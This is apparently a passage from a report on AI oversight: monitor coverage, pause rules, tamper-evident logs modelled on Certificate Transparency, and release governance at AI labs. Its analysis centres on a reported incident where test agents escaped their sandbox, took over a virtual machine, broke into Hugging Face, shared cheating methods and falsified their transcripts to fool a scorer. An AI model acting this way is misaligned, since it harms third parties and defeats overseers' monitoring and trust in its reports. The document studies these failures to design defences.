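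OpenAI reduces the problem in two ways. It sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors did not flag. With the figures above, this raises the share caught only from 72.9% to 73.3%, but it lets OpenAI estimate how much the detectors are missing. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* also reports that training runs for the most advanced models, and all internal coding traffic, go straight to the reviewer, which would raise the share caught for that activity to 81%.

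The network records come last in the sequence, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't bring back a case that the reviewer has already dismissed. They would be more useful if they could also trigger alarms on their own. OpenAI's conventional security monitoring can do this, and a tool of that kind raised the alerts on June 27 and July 19. The company is now adding more sensors to it, along with tripwires, which are decoys that only an intruder should touch.

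OpenAI estimated in August that all this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. The monitoring also relies heavily on models writing down their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary, argues that OpenAI's newer models are harder to monitor this way and that OpenAI has played down the problem. This objection is a reason to keep detectors that use other evidence, even where they seem to duplicate the reading of transcripts.

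### The claim of an earlier warning

In August, OpenAI wrote that the monitor it was using by then would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. In October, it reported a fuller test that replayed the agents' recorded behaviour to its current monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

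Both are OpenAI's own claims about what would have happened, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had also studied the incident closely before it ran the replay, so the test was easier than an unfamiliar attack would be. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, so the replay's timing was probably counted from a later escape.

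The larger problem is that OpenAI's staff had received much earlier warnings. The internal team noticed the agents' behaviour about 46 days before the break-in, the security tool alerted staff 14 days before, and the outage came six days before. A page 30 hours ahead would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the tests, and the person on call in June had advised against stopping them. The replay measured how much earlier an alert would have come, but not whether it would have led to a better decision.

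### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's most important change concerns the decision to stop an activity. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the activity continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

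Such a rule could have made a large difference on July 19. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If staff had paused the tests after 30 minutes, at 12:33, the agents would have been idle two hours later, when they in fact read the 956 secrets. This assumes that the alert would have ranked as critical, which was less obvious at the time than it is now.

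The rule's effect on June 27 is harder to judge, because the responders had found an explanation and thought it acceptable. If "false positive" means that nothing unauthorised happened, the rule would have required a pause. If responders may also use the term for activity they consider harmless, they could have let the run continue and complied with the rule. Heron's company should define the term in writing and list the events that always require a pause, such as any unapproved contact with the internet.

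A low threshold for pausing is easy to justify when a pause costs little. Suppose that pausing Heron for a day wastes $50,000 of computing time and that a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. If a pause would prevent the break-in, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.5%. This calculation leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms, which could lead staff to raise the threshold or to spend their 30 minutes looking for an excuse to carry on.

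The rule also depends on people responding to pages. In August, OpenAI was building a system that would end a test if the staff it paged did not respond quickly. That would protect against a sleeping engineer or a broken pager, much as a reactor's protection system defaults to a safe state when it loses power. The system would not have helped in June, when staff did respond. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported in August that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, but OpenAI's report at that point still left the pause to its teams.

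OpenAI has since moved further towards automatic action. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes safeguards that OpenAI announced in November. Training now takes place without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff on call can no longer decide to let the run continue.

### Several detectors, one decision to stop

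OpenAI is making its security controls more independent of each other while centralising its response to incidents. The two changes address different failures. If one detector misses something, another that works differently may catch it. A response fails when the people who know something can't act or assume that someone else will, and adding more people with partial knowledge can make that worse.

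Pooling the warnings would have helped because several weak signs can justify a decision that none of them justifies alone. Suppose Heron's company thinks there is a 1% chance that a test is out of control, and will pause the test if its estimate reaches 10%. Each of three warning signs is five times as likely to appear if the test is out of control. A team that sees one sign should raise its estimate to about 5%, a team that sees two to about 20%, and a team that sees all three to about 56%. If three teams each see a different sign, none of them pauses the test, though each has reasoned correctly from what it knows. These figures assume that the signs are independent, so two alerts about the same network scan should count as one.

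OpenAI's teams were also separated by subject. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later recognised that misaligned behaviour had driven it. A security engineer who finds a compromised service will naturally repair it, whereas a researcher who studies model behaviour might ask what the agents had learned from using it. The new response plan specifies which teams must take part and who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders or restart.

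Stopping a model everywhere is difficult without central control. OpenAI recorded all work with the model family behind the break-in as shut down by July 23, but found another version still receiving a little traffic and shut it down on July 29. It has since built a system called Control Room, which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches.

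A central switch and a single decision-maker each reintroduce a single point of failure. The switch needs a cruder backup, such as a way to cut a group of machines off from the network without using the same software. To avoid depending on one decision-maker, stopping a test should be much easier than restarting it. Anyone on call for Heron could pause a test, and if nobody answered an alert, the test would stop automatically. Only the named owner could restart it, and only after the team that raised the alarm had confirmed that the fix addressed the problem it saw.

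The July 7 restart shows why deciding who can restart a service needs as much attention as deciding who can stop it. By then, OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise, taken the service down and told the manufacturer about the flaw. Those were strong responses, but they gained less than two days. If restarting had required the agreement of the people who investigated the June alert, they could have asked whether agents would still be able to leave each other messages.

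### What critics add

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate because the company did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's and noted that it omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

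These omissions matter because most of what is known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. According to Forlini, the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so their investigation did not cover the decisions in May and June. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled in those weeks that came to nothing. The advice on June 27 was a serious lapse if there were only two, but an understandable error if there were 500, in which case ranking alerts better would help more than having a better engineer review them.

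California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The published timeline neither proves nor refutes these allegations. If they are true, commercial pressure could weaken every part of the new system at once, from the rating of alerts to the decision to restart. Although OpenAI's response plan would give the restart decision a clear owner, that owner would still work for OpenAI.

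## Logs: copies held by separate operators, and records an agent can reach

Companies copy a log so that investigators still have it if a disk fails, an employee deletes it or an AI agent breaks into the server that holds it. Copying does not correct a false entry. Web browsers rely on public logs run by several organisations, which have learned how to detect alterations and where that detection fails. An agent may also be able to influence its own record before anyone copies it.

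### What a copy protects

A second copy of Heron's log, at a site that fails independently, makes losing the record much less likely. But if Heron deletes a folder and the log records that it only listed the files, every copy will contain the same false entry. Investigators who compare the copies may then trust the entry more than they would have trusted a single copy, because the copies agree.

The copies all come from the same recorder, so they all repeat its false entry. Where the company records Heron's actions therefore matters more than how many copies exist. A record made elsewhere, such as the file server's own list of deletions, would contradict the false entry.

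### DigiNotar and the case for public logs

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can sign a certificate for any site.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked many of the certificates, but it missed the Google one and told neither the browser makers nor the public. The interception came to light in late August, when an Iranian user's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of Google's keys, displayed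 a warning.

DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so they could not rely on the logs to rule out further false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within a month.

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list certificates. Authorities submit their certificates to several logs, and browsers reject a certificate that arrives without evidence that it was submitted. A site's owner can then search the logs for certificates that it never requested. The logs don't filter out false certificates, because owners need to be able to find them there. The system works because the site's owner, who is outside it, knows which entries are wrong.

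### Proving that a log has only grown

The logs use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the data changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same value. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, describes each log as a binary tree in which every node contains a hash of the two nodes below it. The certificates are at the bottom. For a log with four entries, A to D, the operator calculates

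a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)

The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. Engineers call this signed statement a tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that the tree contains a particular entry. To prove that C is there, the operator supplies d and ab. The reader calculates c from their own copy of C, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and checks that the result matches the signed root. The reader needs two hashes for a log of four entries, and only about 30 for a log of a billion.

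A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log only added to an earlier one. Suppose a reader saved the root, ab, when the log contained just A and B. After adding C and D, the operator supplies cd, and the reader checks that H(ab, cd) equals the new root. If the operator had since replaced A, the check would fail, and the operator could not find a substitute for cd that made it pass.

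Neither proof shows whether an entry is true. If the operator adds a false record of Heron's actions, both proofs will still be valid.

### What browsers require

Browsers don't normally check either proof before they accept a certificate. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that an operator who published a new tree once a day would delay certificates by 12 hours on average, but site owners expect them almost immediately. The designers therefore let operators reply at once with a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate soon. Operators of the older type of log have up to 24 hours to add it. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows no more than a minute for a newer type that Let's Encrypt is adopting.

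A single log operator might break its promise, so browsers require timestamps from more than one. According to Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs built-in timestamps from two different logs, and one valid for longer needs three. The timestamps must come from at least two operators. If the website sends the timestamps separately, two are enough whatever the certificate's lifetime. Hardenize (2020), a web security company, reported that Apple would also require three timestamps from two operators for certificates lasting more than six months.

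Chrome used to require one timestamp to come from a log run by Google. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) traces that rule to a time when there were few log operators. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the current rule for certificates issued from April 15, 2022.

Hiding a false certificate now takes an authority and two log operators, or fewer parties if the authority also runs a log, as DigiCert and Sectigo do. New operators must assert that they are organisationally independent of all existing ones, and must tell Google if that changes. But Hardenize noted that most logs ran the same code, so one serious flaw could compromise several, and that a government could compel operators based in the same country. The browser rules require separate ownership but not different software or locations.

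Chrome also stops enforcing the policy when its list of approved logs is more than 70 days old. *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy* (Tong, 2026) notes the same limit in Firefox. Without this limit, an outdated browser might reject valid certificates from new logs and lock its user out of much of the web. Heron's company can instead pause an agent when its log is unavailable, because that does less harm than locking a user out.

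### When a log shows different histories

Suppose a log operator wants to help an attacker use a false certificate, D. It shows the victim a tree containing A, B, C and D, and shows the owner of the impersonated site a tree containing A, B, C and E. The proofs for each tree are valid. But the operator has signed two different roots for a log of four entries, so anyone who obtains both has evidence of misconduct.

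The difficulty is getting both roots to one party that can compare them. An early draft of the standard by Laurie said that comparing roots and consistency proofs would efficiently expose an operator that shows different views to different clients. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a later draft from the internet standards body IETF, advises readers to treat each log as a trusted third party, because such an operator can evade the auditing.

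The original plan was for browsers to exchange tree heads, a process engineers call gossip. Educated Guesswork reported that no browser was known to have done this, because browsers have no ordinary way to find one another. Chrome instead queries Google about the timestamps from a small sample of connections. This can reveal a certificate that is missing from the logs, but only after the user has accepted it, and the check depends on Google.

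In practice, people who run independent checking services detect altered logs. These services download every entry, recalculate the root and compare it with the one the operator signed. Andrew Ayer runs one called Cert Spotter. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) reports that a log run by the company Venafi was serving a different certificate at position 90,160 from the one Ayer had recorded there.

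Ayer recounts on agwa.name that in June 2021 Cert Spotter found that the first 65,569,149 entries of a DigiCert log did not produce the root DigiCert had signed. The Chrome team and another user had also noticed problems. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, the announcement that followed, attributed the error to a single flipped bit, perhaps from a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. Nobody could repair the entry, because they would have had to find data that matched the damaged hash, so Chrome retired the log.

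A hash tree makes a log easy to check but also brittle, and having several logs compensates for that brittleness. When DigiCert retired an earlier log, it said the system remained reliable because certificate authorities post certificates to more than one log (DigiCert, 2020).

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four of those involved inconsistent tree heads. The causes he lists are mostly operational, such as a botched database recovery or a test log connected to live data, and he attributes none to a dishonest operator. The checking services have therefore been good at catching accidents, but there is little evidence of how well they would work against an operator who deliberately showed them a clean history.

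### False entries in agents' transcripts

Certificate logs mainly guard against changes to an entry after submission. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 created a different problem by falsifying their transcripts as they worked.

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In at least 96, or about 7%, an agent misstated some of its own actions or their results. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had solved their tasks. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had set up no such check.

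The 7% describes a set of transcripts, mostly from the roughly 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board, where agents shared ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the figure is not a rate for its agents in general. It is probably an underestimate even for these transcripts, because the investigators searched them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and the search missed several falsifications that they knew about.

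OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, also describes agents trying to tamper with their outputs and message logs. OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors "ultimately see". The table compares the two claims.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly from agents that used the message board | Attempts that OpenAI observed in its investigation |
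| Period | Almost entirely July 7–13, 2026 | Not stated for this claim |
| Finding | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders and monitors ultimately see |
| Left open | Subtler falsification, and edits made after the event | Attempts that OpenAI did not observe, and what "affected" covers |

The claims conflict only if OpenAI's graders and monitors read the same transcripts that the investigators received, and if "affected" includes false content as well as later alteration. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model would have read transcripts like theirs, which makes the first condition plausible. The second is unclear. If OpenAI meant that no agent changed a log after the system had written it, both claims can be true, because the investigators found no successful edits of that kind either. They could not rule out such edits,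 especially since agents got further into OpenAI's systems after July 13.

Neither document resolves the question. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI could resolve it by saying which logs it meant and comparing the 96 transcripts with records made elsewhere in its systems. Until then, its statement is stronger evidence that the logs were hard to alter than that their contents were all true.

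A careful monitor might have recognized the entries as false, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought and the same transcripts showed their preparations. But a company can't count on agents continuing to write their reasoning so frankly.

### A log design for Heron

Heron's company should therefore start with the recorder. The servers that run the model can record Heron's reasoning and the commands it requests, and a machine outside Heron's working environment can record which commands actually run. Any service Heron contacts can record the requests it receives.

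A recorder has to be well outside the agent's test environment. OpenAI reports that on July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine surrounding their test environment, so a recorder on that machine would have been within their reach. A recorder on the network or the underlying physical computer would have been harder to reach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could change log files within their own environment, but these files were not the main record, and some of the agents realised this.

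The company should store each entry before the command runs, so that Heron can't act first and interfere with the record afterwards. Ayer recommends the equivalent for certificate logs, where operators have sometimes issued a timestamp and then lost the certificate. He estimates that this and his other two recommendations would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures. If storing an entry takes 20 milliseconds, a run of 5,000 commands would take an extra 100 seconds, which is a small delay for the added protection.

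Separate credentials limit what an intruder can do with any one of them. The recorder's account should be able to add entries but not read or delete them, and Heron should have no account on the log. Like the monitors' keys, the log should have its own administrators.

Write-once storage prevents anyone, including an administrator, from changing or deleting an entry before a set date, which may depend partly on the law. Ayer points out that operators of certificate logs never need to update or delete an entry, so they can keep the logs in simple files that never change. Agent logs are similar, except that they may contain personal data that the company must later erase. The company can encrypt each run's log with a separate key and destroy that key when it needs to erase the log. Destroying a key also destroys evidence, so it should require two people from different teams.

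A copy at another site, with different administrators, protects against fire, deletion and a compromised account. Another organisation could also hold a full copy, but it can detect tampering without one. The company could arrange the entries in a hash tree and send the signed root to two outside bodies every minute. With a common hash function, each root is 32 bytes, so each body would receive about 46 kilobytes a day, excluding signatures. The roots reveal nothing useful about the entries. If the company later rewrote a transcript, the new root would not match the one the outside bodies held. The two bodies should also compare roots, which they can do by email, in case the company has sent them different ones. Browsers have struggled to make this comparison because there are billions of them.

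The roots can't restore a lost log or reveal an entry that was false from the start. To find false entries, the company has to compare records made at different points. If 7% of transcripts contained a false entry and a comparison always exposed it, checking 40 transcripts at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one transcript in a thousand contained a false entry, the company would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance, so a program should check every transcript.

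The program will also find harmless mismatches. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because its environment had restarted. If one in a thousand of Heron's 100,000 daily commands mismatched for a reason like this, staff would have 100 cases a day to explain. They would probably soon stop checking carefully, so it is worth fixing the causes before relying on the alarm.

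### The cost of keeping more

Storage is a minor expense. Suppose Heron completes 10,000 runs a day and each transcript takes up 20 megabytes. That comes to 200 gigabytes a day, or 73 terabytes a year. A company that trains AI models can manage that much storage, but will find it harder to keep the transcripts confidential.

Even certificate logs have this problem, although certificates contain little private information. Apple warns organisations that they may be unable to use Certificate Transparency for internal servers whose existence they can't reveal. Heron's transcripts could contain customers' files, medical details or unpublished code. Requests for proofs can also reveal information. A browser that requests a proof for one certificate reveals which site its user is visiting, and an outsider who requests a proof for one run reveals to Heron's company which run is under investigation.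 The outsider could hide this by requesting proofs for a whole day's runs.

Transcripts can also reveal how a company trains its models. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, to protect its intellectual property. A company reluctant to publish such excerpts will be more reluctant to give another organisation the full record.

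Stored transcripts are also worth stealing. They may contain passwords or working attack methods, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were partly looking for records of other agents' test runs. Each full copy is another place to steal them from. Suppose each site has a 1% chance a year of losing its copy and a separate 1% chance of having it stolen. The table shows how the risks change with the number of sites if the sites are independent.

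| Full copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | about 2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | about 3% |

The second copy removes almost all the risk of loss but adds one percentage point of theft risk. The third adds another point and prevents almost no further loss. On these figures, Heron's company should keep two full copies and give everyone else only the roots. Encryption would reduce the harm from a theft if the keys are stored apart from the copies. The keys need their own backup, since losing them would make both copies unreadable.

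## Release decisions: who can stop a model

Monitors and logs help a company deal with a model that is already in use. A release review can stop a model before then, but only if a reviewer has the power to refuse. At the leading AI companies, several groups review a new model, but most can only advise. OpenAI's chief executive decides, and the board can overrule the decision. At Anthropic, under a policy it replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and a safety officer decided together. Google DeepMind's published rules do not name the people who decide.

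### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for models that might contribute to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

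A release goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study.
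3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen and how well the safeguards prevent it. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or recommends stronger safeguards or different conditions.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

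The advisory group makes the final decision only on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. Executives can decide everything else without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. They also appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so a member who objects too often may not get a second term. A negative recommendation still has some force because OpenAI records the group's reasoning and lets employees request a summary, which leaves evidence if an executive ignores the advice.

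The board committee is further from the people who want the release, though it was not at first. CIO Dive reported in 2024 that its first members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and four senior staff, among them the heads of preparedness and security, so Altman would have helped to oversee his own decisions. Later that year, OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release.

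The committee can stop a model, but the framework does not require the committee's approval before each release. So the committee has to notice a problem in time, and it learns about the model largely from the executives whose decision it is reviewing.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it makes the board of OpenAI's Irish company responsible for overseeing these risks in the EU. The board's role does not appear to add a second check on releases, because the document describes no separate vote for the board and refers readers to the 2025 framework for how OpenAI makes release decisions.

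### Who decides that the standard has been met

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for hacking and described stronger safeguards for its release. AFP reported that the rollout to selected customers began two days later. OpenAI may well have done the necessary work over the preceding weeks, but it also decided that the model had reached the threshold, wrote the standard and judged that the standard had been met. The strictness of the rule therefore depended on OpenAI's own judgement.

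That judgement depends on the people who run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The dispute matters for release decisions because evaluators who answer to product managers could face pressure over a report before the advisory group reads it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have structured safety documentation even earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning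 run.

Earlier gates make sense, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Reviewers at an earlier gate also face less pressure, because nobody has promised customers a date yet. However, OpenAI writes only that the advisory group "may" review these determinations. If the research team runs the early gate alone, the gate adds no independent reviewer.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

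*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave a designated safety official a share in release decisions. Staff sent reports on a model's abilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and release decisions. The board approved the policy and received the reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, advised on changes to the policy and received each decision and its supporting evidence before Anthropic went ahead.

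The board and the trust therefore had a chance to object, but the policy did not require their approval for release. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged with the people who make decisions or with those who challenge them. This matters because an officer who helped to plan a release is poorly placed to reject it. The policy let staff report breaches anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct could bypass the officer and go to members of the board.

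Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Without such a pledge, an officer who wants to stop a model has to win the argument each time instead of pointing to a commitment.

Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but does not identify them. An outsider can't tell whether those bodies include the managers responsible for the product, or whether a single member can block a release. Google may have a strict procedure that it has not published.

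| Who | Part in a release | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the tests and safeguards | None, it recommends |
| OpenAI's chief executive or delegate | Decides | Yes |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Oversee the decision | Yes, by delaying or reversing it |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Decide | Yes |
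| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (2025 policy) | Receive the decision and evidence before release | No approval required |
| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Not specified | Not specified |

### A test in India and a shelved release

A review body that can formally veto a release can still fail if somebody can bypass it. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested its Bing search engine in India with an early version of GPT-4 before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the model. The account came from a former OpenAI employee, and Microsoft disputed it when the article appeared.

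If the account is right, the requirement for board approval was a promise between two companies that no software enforced. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start a test without the board's approval. The people who ran the test may also have thought that a small trial in one country did not count as a release. Heron's company could guard against both problems by defining a release as any use by people outside the company, and by setting its servers to block such use unless the reviewers have digitally signed the model. Server administrators could still switch the check off, so the company should log any attempt and alert the reviewers.

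In the second case, the release check stopped the model. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI later cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

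This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a valuable model close to its launch. It is little help in judging whether the gate is independent, because OpenAI has not published who made the decision or whether anyone opposed it. The advisory group may have recommended against release and persuaded reluctant executives, or the executives may equally have reached the same view first. They had strong reasons of their own to be careful after the Hugging Face break-in, because a second embarrassment of that size could have harmed the company more than a late product.

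The independence of a release review is tested when the reviewers object to a release that the company's leaders want, but outsiders rarely see those cases. OpenAI could publish how many times its executives have overruled the advisory group, without naming the models. If the figure were zero, readers would also need to know how often the group had recommended against a release, because it might never have done so.

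### What the written frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, all of which had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, including governance. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked the results for consistency.

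The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could evidently make much stronger commitments. The gap between the median and the best available commitments was widest in governance, where the scores were 20% and 75%.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
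|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |

Internal audit was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0%, and Microsoft scored highest, with 50%. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for a board risk committee. Anthropic came third with 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less.

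These grades measure written commitments, so a company with careful reviewers and a brief policy would score badly, while one that ignores its detailed policy would score well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Companies also get credit for having a process, even if it works poorly. OpenAI's 90% reflects the powers its board committee has on paper, and would be the same if the committee had never questioned a release.

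The assessors disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall. They published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

### Three lines and an internal auditor

Many large companies organise their controls in what auditors call the three-lines model. The first line is the people who build, run and sell the product, and so take the risks. The second line is the risk managers, compliance officers and safety staff who set limits and challenge the first line's decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board.

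For Heron, the first line includes the training team and the head of the launch. A safety team in the second line decides which tests the model must pass. An internal auditor might later check the last ten releases to see whether anyone dropped a test, whether the safety team saw the full results, and whether any launch went ahead despite an objection. The auditor normally wouldn't approve releases, because they would then be auditing decisions they had helped make.

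The three lines model therefore provides only one point at which Heron can be stopped. The second line can argue about the decision at that point, and the third can check afterwards whether the argument was fair. The lines can also overlap. OpenAI's advisory group does the work of a second line, but its members are company leaders, and some of them may run teams that build the models.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what the third line could examine at an AI company. Auditors could examine the model itself, for example by checking whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour. They could also examine the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or the company's governance, including release gates and the power to override them.

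Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways to draw out a model's abilities. Auditing governance is cheap and hardly slows development, but a dangerous model can still have every required signature. Gomez and colleagues regard a mixture as the most resilient. They also favour an audit chief employed by the company who can bring in outside specialists, since employees can see secrets that the company would hesitate to show a contractor.

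Their ratings of cost and delay are judgements, and they report no trial at an AI company. One practical difficulty is how often models are released. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would have three new releases to examine each time. Annual audits may be enough to check rules about who can overrule whom, because those rules change slowly, but they are far too infrequent to check a claim that a particular model is safe.

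Independence is harder still, because an internal auditor is an employee, and reporting to the board protects the auditor only if the board is willing to confront the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett, who earlier identified this as a particular problem in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

### Is a second release review worth the cost?

Auditors usually report their findings too late to stop the release of the model they audited. A company that wants more protection before release could add a second review with its own staff and its own power to block the release. How much protection this adds depends mostly on whether the second review produces its own evidence.

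Suppose Heron has a dangerous ability, and the company's tests have an 8% chance of missing it. If the tests do find it, a review panel has a 5% chance of misjudging the results and approving the model anyway. With one panel, the chance that Heron gets through is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 12.6%

A second panel that reads the same test results can correct the first panel's misjudgement but can't see what the tests missed:

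0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05² = 8.2%

The company could do almost as well with a single panel and better tests. Halving the tests' miss rate to 4% would reduce the chance of failure to 8.8%. If the second panel ran its own tests, and they failed independently of the first panel's, the chance would fall to 0.126², or 1.6%.

The real benefit would be smaller, because two teams may try the same published tests, and a model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test could fool both. But different testers do find different things. OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because someone with better techniques may get more out of the model. A second team that starts from the raw model might find abilities the first team missed.

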